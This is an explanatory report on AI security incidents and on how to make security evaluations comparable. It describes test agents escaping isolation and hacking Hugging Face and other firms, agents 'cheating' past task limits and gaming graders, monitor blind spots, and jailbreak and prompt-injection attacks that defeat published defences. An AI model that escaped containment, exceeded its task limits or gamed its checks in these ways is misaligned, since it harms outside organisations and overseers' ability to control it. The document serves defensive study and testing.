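Developers needed monitoring and recovery plans for their own laboratories too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got past the isolation and broke into the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI later identified other organisations whose exposed login details the models had used.

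Hugging Face announced the attack without naming its source. The following week, OpenAI confirmed that its own agent was responsible, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). OpenAI had detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour, but there had been earlier signs. In May, its agents had communicated with one another in an unintended way, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them.

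OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This suggests that it was monitoring its customers more closely than its own tests of a highly capable model. The company now plans stricter network and access controls for research, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the reasoning its models write down, and a central process for responding to incidents. The plan addresses the weaknesses OpenAI found, but outsiders have only the company's account of those weaknesses.

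OpenAI was not the only company with such incidents. Anthropic had three, which began in an evaluator's test environment. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also names Google and Meta, and links to reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI breached an outside firm.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the OpenAI agent did what it was asked to do but cheated to do it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). He disagreed with headlines that described the agent as having gone rogue. If he is right, improving the model's goals would not have been enough, because the developer also had to state and enforce the limits of the task.

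### The October guidance

On 16 October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) refers to AI as "super intelligence", the government's new term. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. NSA (2026) lists unauthorised network activity, data exfiltration and the compromise of other systems as examples of the harm from control incidents.

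The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. **Prepare.** Companies should give agents only the access a task requires, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop them quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also agree how to score severity, run drills, and open a channel through which affected outsiders can report.
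2. **Detect.** They should watch for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves.
3. **Respond.** They should preserve and analyse the evidence, and shut the activity down.
4. **Recover.** They should verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work.
5. **Report.** They should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

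OpenAI might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if, after its July outage, it had stopped its agents until it had checked the containment. Repairing only the first flaw would not have been enough, because the agents later escaped through a different one. A channel for receiving outside reports might also have helped, because Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was attacking it but didn't know whom to call.

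Detection is harder because there is so much activity to monitor. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. People can't review all of the activity, but an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the model it monitors. The agencies want companies to test their controls with both people and AI systems before use, and to use AI for these tests only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

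The definition excludes the many cases in which an outsider directs the agent through prompt injection or a backdoor, because the agencies do not treat those actions as uninstructed. If the water utility's assistant opened a valve without instructions, it would cause a control incident. If it followed an instruction in a contractor's report, the same action would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes sense for finding the cause, but a company that counted only control incidents would miss the attacks that critical sectors have most reason to fear.

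### The theft from Binance

A theft in late October 2026 belongs to this second group. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's AI tools.

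How much AI mattered to the theft is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the victim introduced the new element by installing a tool that the thieves could turn against it. That fits a long history of thefts that began with a deceived employee. But the theft may still have depended on the tool. To settle the question, investigators would have to determine whether the thieves could have reached the money with the tool switched off.

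Companies can already treat an internal AI tool like an employee with powerful access by limiting what it may do, recording its actions, and requiring someone else to approve large transfers.

### When attacks take minutes

On 30 November CISA warned about intruders who use AI agents to automate parts of their attacks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The intruders use the same methods and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster, attack more organisations and try more routes into each.

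Most of the advice is therefore familiar: taking systems off the internet, installing updates promptly and dividing networks. To address speed in particular, CISA wants organisations to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, copy logs to a separate system that intruders can't alter, and name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and tested in advance.

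Even approval in advance may not be fast enough. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, AI models got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Suppose a utility's software raises an alarm after 4 minutes. An analyst looks at it 15 minutes later, and a manager takes another 20 minutes to approve cutting the connection, so the utility acts after 39 minutes. If the analyst has approval in advance, the utility still needs 19 minutes. Only an automatic rule that cuts the connection when the alarm sounds would be fast enough. Such a rule will sometimes cut the connection because of a false alarm, so it suits connections the utility can do without, such as the link to an AI adviser.

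Faster attacks also make recovery time more important. A utility that suffers two successful intrusions a year and needs 24 hours to recover from each loses 48 hours of normal service. With six intrusions it would lose 144 hours, and it would have to recover from each in 8 hours to keep the total at 48. That may be difficult if the same attackers have hit neighbouring utilities, because they will all be calling the same outside specialists. Recovery drills should therefore include one without outside help, and should count recovery as complete only when staff have confirmed that the restored system is clean.

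### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

Reporting duties depend on what kind of organisation noticed the problem. The table compares the main ones for AI developers and the critical sectors.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October guidance (US) | Companies training or testing AI agents | Affected parties, government and the public | Voluntary | What the company shares |
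| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 |
| AI code of practice (EU) | Developers that signed it | The EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious security breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish the report |
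| CIRCIA (US, rule pending) | Critical infrastructure operators that the rule covers | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Quarterly anonymous summaries |
| DORA (EU) | Financial institutions | Their financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Yearly anonymous summary; affected clients hear directly |
| Medical device rules (US) | Device makers | FDA | Usually 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Individual reports in a searchable database |

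Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The detailed rule was still pending in late September 2026, and Poireault (2026) described key details as uncertain in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*.

The breach at Hugging Face shows how large the gaps in these reporting duties can be. SB 53 requires a developer to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report the breach to California. The European duties may not apply to models that a developer never releases. A company that is neither critical infrastructure nor a bank may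 also have no sector regulator to report to.

Even where two reporting duties apply to the same incident, the reports may never be compared. If a model update disables payment checks at ten banks, each bank informs its financial supervisor, while any report from the developer goes to an AI regulator. Unless the forms name the model and its version, neither authority can tell that the ten failures had the same cause.

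Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting duties to the public purposes they serve. This would help explain why no single deadline suits everyone. Warning the next victim requires a short report within hours, even if much of it later turns out to be wrong, while learning why a safeguard failed requires a full account that may take months. Anonymized public summaries serve neither purpose if they omit which control failed.

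Companies also share warnings voluntarily, and a 2015 US law protects them from some lawsuits when they do. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew the law for ten years. The FBI also wants simpler reporting. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, describes a six-step programme that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted on 1 December to get reports of possible intrusions quickly to people who can respond.

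### Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

A failure rate needs the number of failures and the number of systems that could have failed. Public reports supply neither. The number of reported incidents in a year is roughly

reported incidents = systems in use × failures per system × share noticed × share of those reported

The same number of reported incidents can be consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a database contains 10 incidents involving AI assistants at utilities. If 10,000 assistants are in use and the database captures half of all failures, there were 20 failures, or one for every 500 assistants. If only 1,000 are in use and the database captures 5% of failures, there were 200 failures, or one for every five assistants.

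A rising incident count is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that systems have become less secure, that more utilities have bought them, or that a reporting duty has come into force. Rao and colleagues add that the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage, that companies have little incentive to report, and that each incident database has its own criteria. One database might list the Binance theft as an AI incident and another as an ordinary theft.

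A handful of the summer breakouts became public, but according to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers told reporters that there may have been hundreds or even thousands. Even a complete list would not show how often agents escape unless it included the total number of test runs.

Developers could publish that number, along with an estimate of how many escapes their monitors miss. Suppose one monitor finds 20 escapes in a set of test runs, a second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's cases. If it also found half of all the escapes, there were about 30. Together the monitors found 25, so they missed about 5. This estimate assumes that the two monitors work independently. If they miss the same kinds of escape, as two similar AI models might, the true number is higher, so one of the two should be a group of people reading a random sample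 of the logs.

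## How to make security evaluations of AI comparable

Incident counts don't give a failure rate, so a hospital or utility that wants to compare two AI products has to rely on tests. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve a defined goal under stated conditions. They choose the goal, the attacker, the number of attempts, the tools, the grader and the version of the system, and changing any one of these can change the rate more than a real difference in security would.

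### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose an attack on a hospital's AI assistant succeeds 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Two vendors could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same product. The 2% figure applies when an attacker gets only one attempt, but 87% is more relevant if they can email a letter every day without anyone noticing the failures.

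A perfect score also leaves uncertainty. As with the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot, after 100 trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a real attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of getting in, a tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success. Automated tests can make that many attempts, but a team of human attackers probably can't.

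These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. If half of the hospital's document types block every attack and the other half let 4% through, the average success rate is still 2%. But an attacker who picks one type at random and tries it 100 times has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, not 87%.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in documents from October 2026), described attempts to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. The tasks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always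 succeed, so some of the attacks must have kept failing however often CAISI repeated them. A tester should therefore publish the rate for each task. Separate rates also matter because the tasks differ in harm, and a low rate for the ransom may matter more than a high one for the harmless email.

Published research has mixed up these measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 answers to each request and used the most promising, while the older method got one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once on 98% of requests.

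Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 2 7B, a set of harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a lot. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The studies used different graders, so the gap between the two figures isn't exact, but much of the jailbreak's success may have come from the number of tries.

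### Fixed attacks and tailored attacks

CAISI's tests also show that results depend heavily on who writes the attacks. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time resisted such attacks better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, practising on some tasks and measuring the results on others. The best succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they had not been written for. The model is long out of date, but both tests used the same model, and a customer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the danger.

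*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks tailored to each defence. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some attacks came from programs that repeatedly revised the wording of an attack based on the results, and others came from more than 500 people in an online competition.

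One defence, which trains a model on known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed public set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive attacks. For two others, which rely on how the developer arranges and labels the text given to the model, the share let through rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Another defence includes a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. An automated attack without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used the published paper and code succeeded 95% of the time.

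These percentages shouldn't be read as a ranking of the defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed the tests that each defence's designers had used, and they warn that the results are not necessarily comparable. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. A hospital needs to know both, since a filter that turns an hour's work into a month's is worth having even if it eventually fails. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers.

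Budgets also matter when comparing people with programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Because this compares a group of people with one program, it doesn't show that a single expert would beat the program.

### Graders who disagree

Somebody has to decide whether each attack worked. Testers with thousands of results usually leave this to another AI model, and its mistakes change the score. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in a formula:

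observed rate = (share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted as successes × (1 − true rate))

In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the grader classifies about 80% of the answers from each system correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different errors on each system. For the first, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so the tester has to check the grader separately for each system.

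Counting failures as successes distorts the measured success rate most when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a grader that recognises 90% of successes but counts 2% of failures as successes will report 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

The list of goals can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had counted as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one to be a clear breach, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answered all ten would have had a 100% failure rate in that category, even though they judged only one request to be a clear breach.

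National AI institutes have measured how often human and AI graders disagree. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third joint exercise by nine institutes, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. In one half of the exercise, two models worked as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. People and two other models then graded the agents' actions. One AI grader disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%.

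The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. An apparent difference in safety between two languages could therefore come from the grader. The human graders also sometimes disagreed, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. In a follow-up on leaks without an attacker, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that such disagreements can make both human and automated grading inconsistent.

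The exercise also shows how a success criterion can mix safety with competence. On ordinary tasks with a hidden risk, an agent failed if it leaked something, but also if it refused the task or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the ordinary tasks because they did not manage to carry them out. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous or that it was incompetent, and a hospital would respond to those differently.

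### Settings, tools and software versions

The other half of the joint exercise tested which settings change a result. Teams from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two public collections and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers worsened one model's results but not the other's. The collection an exercise came from had by far the largest effect.

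The number of attempts also mattered. In the easier collection, one model had a mix of successes and failures across its ten attempts on 57% of the exercises, and the other model did on 49%. The uncertainty in the results shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

This suggests that laboratories need to share and repeat tasks for their results to agree, but may not have to match every setting. The evidence is limited because the exercises measured how well a model attacks, not how well it resists attack, and a stronger model might make better use of a larger budget.

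The institutes' network, NAAIMES, has since written a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide says testers should always grade answers in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same instructions depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because instructions that suit one model may make another look worse than it is. The guide recommends tuning the instructions on one set of questions and reporting results from another, and recording the model's version, the provider and every relevant setting.

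The guide leaves out attack testing and tests of agents, the two kinds of evaluation that matter most to the hospital, but its distinction is still useful for both. Identical attacks don't test two models equally if one developer has already trained its model on those attacks. It is fairer to give the attackers of both models the same time, information and number of attempts, and let them write different attacks.

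### Side-by-side tests of models

CAISI has come closest to this in its evaluations of Chinese models. The first large one, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

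The "12 times" figure is hard to use without the underlying rates, since rates of 6% and 0.5% would call for very different precautions than rates of 60% and 5%. The announcement also quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason for other countries to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) improved the design. It used HijackEval, a private test in which agents handle invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model in practice scenarios, then measured the most successful one in other scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system write attacks tailored to each model, in five separate runs, and recorded how the success rate grew with the number of attacks tried. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these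 attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

A buyer who saw only the results of the public attacks would have thought GLM-5.2 almost immune. The second measurement is more informative because it shows how much effort an attack takes, though it covered only one malicious task and one route of attack. GLM-5.2's fairly good result also counts against the suspicion that CAISI's tests favour American models.

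However, CAISI compared whole set-ups. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, and used the American ones through cloud services with their developers' usual filters. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security. The comparison suits a utility that plans to download GLM-5.2 and run it without extra filters, but is less informative for one that plans to use a hosted version or add its own filters.

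Buyers also need to check what a "cyber" score measures. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes jointly measured how well Moonshot's model could attack other systems. A low score on this measure suggests a lower risk of misuse, but it isn't evidence that the model can resist attacks through a manipulated document.

### A public competition against 13 models

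The largest recent test of agents under prompt injection was a public competition with a $40,000 prize fund, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The agents used office tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

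At least one attack worked on every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since been superseded. Even at 0.5%, a persistent attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

The competition's success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which seems right for an attacker who can practise freely. Submissions would better fit an attacker who practises on a copy and sends only the attacks that look promising.

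The ranking is less certain than the finding that every model is vulnerable. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names, which limits favouritism. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for fairness, but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models with the lowest and highest rates ran in different modes. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper and Google staff did not, although that hardly explains a 17-fold difference.

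The attackers saw the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know, but they could not build up an attack over several messages. The rates are therefore a reasonable way to compare the models under one set of conditions, but a poor forecast of attacks on a real hospital.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester who collects attacks on a weak model and reuses them on a strong one will therefore make the strong one look more secure than it is.

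### Standards that list controls

A common standard could settle many of these choices in advance, but current standards mostly list controls rather than repeatable tests. Controls are measures that a company should have, such as a filter for incoming documents. A repeatable test is a procedure precise enough for two laboratories to get the same result within a stated margin. Some of the documents below are still being drafted, so a buyer should check the current edition before writing one into a contract.

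| Document | Latest confirmed stage | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European Standard, December 2025 | Baseline controls, with no fixed attack test |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft put to a vote in 2025 | Guidance on threats to AI systems and how to address them |
| European standard for Article 15 of the AI Act (prEN 18282) | Draft | Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems |
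| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Security outcomes and priorities |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Concept paper in August 2025, with drafts to follow for each type of use | Controls selected from NIST's general catalogue |
| NIST's practices for automated benchmarks | Draft, early 2026 | How to design, run and report a benchmark, with no set of attacks |

ETSI, a European standards body, is furthest along. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles across five stages, from design to the end of a system's life. It requires developers to test their systems but lets them choose the attacks and the pass mark. A companion document on checking whether products conform, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to the public-sector news site wired-gov. Whether two certificates against the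 ETSI standard are comparable will depend largely on that document.

The European standard for Article 15 of the EU AI Act has more legal weight. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and the Act presumes that a company meets this requirement if it follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has formally recognised. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have recognised a finished text by early December 2026. Until it does, each company has to show that its system meets the requirement without relying on that presumption.

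One advantage of NIST's overlays is that the catalogue they draw on has a companion guide for assessing each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms. Two assessors who follow the guide should agree on whether a hospital has a filter, but they may disagree about how well it works because the guide doesn't specify the attacks or the attacker's budget.

NIST's benchmark practices are the closest thing to a test method. CAISI (2026) described them in February as recently released for comment, and in July the international network's guide still cited the initial draft.

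Lists of controls can also give false comfort. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports 136 security concerns that five researchers found by reading three older AI frameworks line by line, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Four industry experts then checked the findings. These findings are largely a matter of judgement, and the frameworks were never meant as security standards. But organisations use them that way, and a hospital could follow one fully without learning whether a forged letter can change a prescription.

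Gekker and colleagues recommend specifications for attack tests. These would make security evaluations more comparable than another list of controls would, as long as the specifications set the same attacker budget and success criterion for every evaluation.

### What Common Criteria achieved and what it cost

Governments solved a similar problem in the 1990s with Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The maker writes a "security target", which names the exact version of the product, the assets to protect, the threats and the assumptions about how customers will use it. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues the certificate. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations.

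The certificates are comparable because of shared protection profiles, each of which sets the requirements for one type of product. Two firewalls certified against the same profile have been examined in roughly the same way against the same written list of threats. A buyer in one country can use the work of a laboratory in another, and the maker doesn't have to pay for a second examination.

Security certification can be slow and narrow, as it was for Windows 2000. Microsoft released the system in February 2000 but received its certificate only in October 2002, a year after the next version, Windows XP, had gone on sale. The profile used for the evaluation assumed well-managed computers and users who were not hostile, so it covered careless or casual misuse more than determined attackers. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in both versions. The certificate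 was accurate, but many customers probably thought it covered far more than it did.

A 32-month delay would be unworkable for a model that its provider updates every month. The narrow scope is a smaller problem, and even useful, if the buyer reads it.

AI testers could borrow the security target and the shared profile without the lengthy certification. A profile for AI assistants in hospitals might specify the assets, the attackers and the minimum number of attack attempts, and a laboratory could rerun the automated tests within days of each update. The slower, more thorough evaluation makes sense for parts that rarely change, such as chips that protect weights or the device that limits a pump's pressure.

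### A minimum test report

Agreeing on a profile will take years, but testers could start reporting their results in a common format now. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define the threat and the success criterion before measuring, and to report the grader's errors for each system. A test of a critical service also has to cover what happens after an attack succeeds.

The table shows an example of such a report for a fictional hospital AI assistant that reads referral letters and drafts medication orders for doctors to sign. All the numbers are made up.

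| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Order assistant 4.2, with the model, instructions, filters and permissions saved on 9 November 2026 |
| Asset | Correct drug names and doses in draft orders |
| Attacker's knowledge | Can send referral letters but cannot log in; has a full description of the filters |
| Attacker's budget | Two experienced testers, ten working days, 20 letters for each of 60 fictional patients |
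| Success criterion | Two pharmacists, working separately, both judge the draft order likely to cause harm |
| Attempts and result | 1,200 letters produced 14 harmful drafts (1.2%), affecting 9 of the 60 patients (15%) |
| Uncertainty | 8–26% of patients at 95% confidence; the pharmacists disagreed about 11 further drafts |
| Effect on the service | In a simulation, doctors signed 3 of the 14 harmful drafts; the filters wrongly held back 10 of 500 ordinary letters |
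| Time to recover | 6 minutes to switch the assistant off; 9 hours to find and recheck every order it had drafted |
| Expiry | 9 May 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the model, instructions, filters or permissions |

The result row needs both percentages because a vendor would prefer to advertise 1.2%, but an attacker who can send 20 letters about one patient has roughly a 15% chance of getting a harmful draft. The pharmacists' 11 disagreements also matter, since counting them all as successful attacks would raise the 1.2% to 2.1%.

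The doctors caught 11 of the 14 harmful drafts, but the hospital should treat this result with caution. With so few cases, the true share of harmful drafts that doctors would sign could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%. The 500 ordinary letters test whether the filter also blocks harmless text, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the assistant useless.

The report's asset row doesn't include patients' records, so assessing whether an attacker could extract them requires a second report. An auditor reviewing a developer, or a bank running a threat-led test, could use the same fields with different assets and attackers.

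The form also shows when a comparison is too weak to use. Suppose a rival product goes through the same test and the attackers succeed for 3 of 60 patients, or 5%, compared with 15% for the first product. The rival's range is roughly 2–14%, which overlaps with the first product's 8–26%, and the difference could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 15%, the hospital would need about 140 fictional patients for each product. If the rival's brochure gives only "0.4% on a public list of attacks", adding patients won't make the results comparable, because the two vendors have measured different things.

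### Tests that vendors can prepare for

Once vendors know the questions in a fixed test, they can train on them, as the developers of some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke did with known attacks. This can also happen unintentionally, because public test material ends up in the text that models learn from. Models may also cheat during a test. CAISI searched the records of its own agent evaluations and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the grader.

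Critics can also argue that one test can't suit every sector. A hospital has to guard against wrong doses, a water utility against overloaded mains, and a bank against fraudulent payments. Grading the results takes a pharmacist at the hospital and an engineer at the utility. An average score across the three sectors wouldn't be useful to anyone.

A test with three parts would avoid both objections to a single public exam. The first part, a shared core, would use the same scenarios, budgets and form everywhere, and anyone could repeat it. An independent laboratory would keep the second part hidden and replace it regularly. People who work in the sector would write the third. The hospital would publish the three results separately. If a product let through 1% of the attacks in the core and 12% in a hidden part of similar difficulty, the vendor had probably tuned the product to the core.

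Parts of this already exist. HijackEval is private. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks, and they will run the full benchmark for researchers who ask. They also plan to hold competitions with new scenarios every quarter.

Hidden tests become less secret each time a laboratory runs them on a hosted model, because the attacks pass through the provider's servers, where the provider could record them and train on them. A contract can forbid this, but the laboratory can't easily check whether the provider complies, so it has to keep writing new tests.

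With new material, this year's attacks may also be harder to resist than last year's. To check, the laboratory can run an old open-weight model, which never changes, on both editions. If attacks on it succeed 10% of the time in the first edition and 20% in the second, the second is harder, and a product whose rate rose from 5% to 8% may not have become less secure. CAISI already makes a related comparison for capabilities, using a statistical method called item response theory. It places models on one scale even when they were given different tests, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Doing the same for security will be more difficult when the attacks adapt to each model.

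Outsiders would also have to trust whoever keeps the hidden attacks. CAISI has the skill, but it describes its work in announcements as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, so a Chinese developer could fairly object to being graded by it alone. Several institutes from the international network could each write some of the hidden attacks and each run the full set. If their results for the same product differed by more than chance would explain, their methods would still need work.
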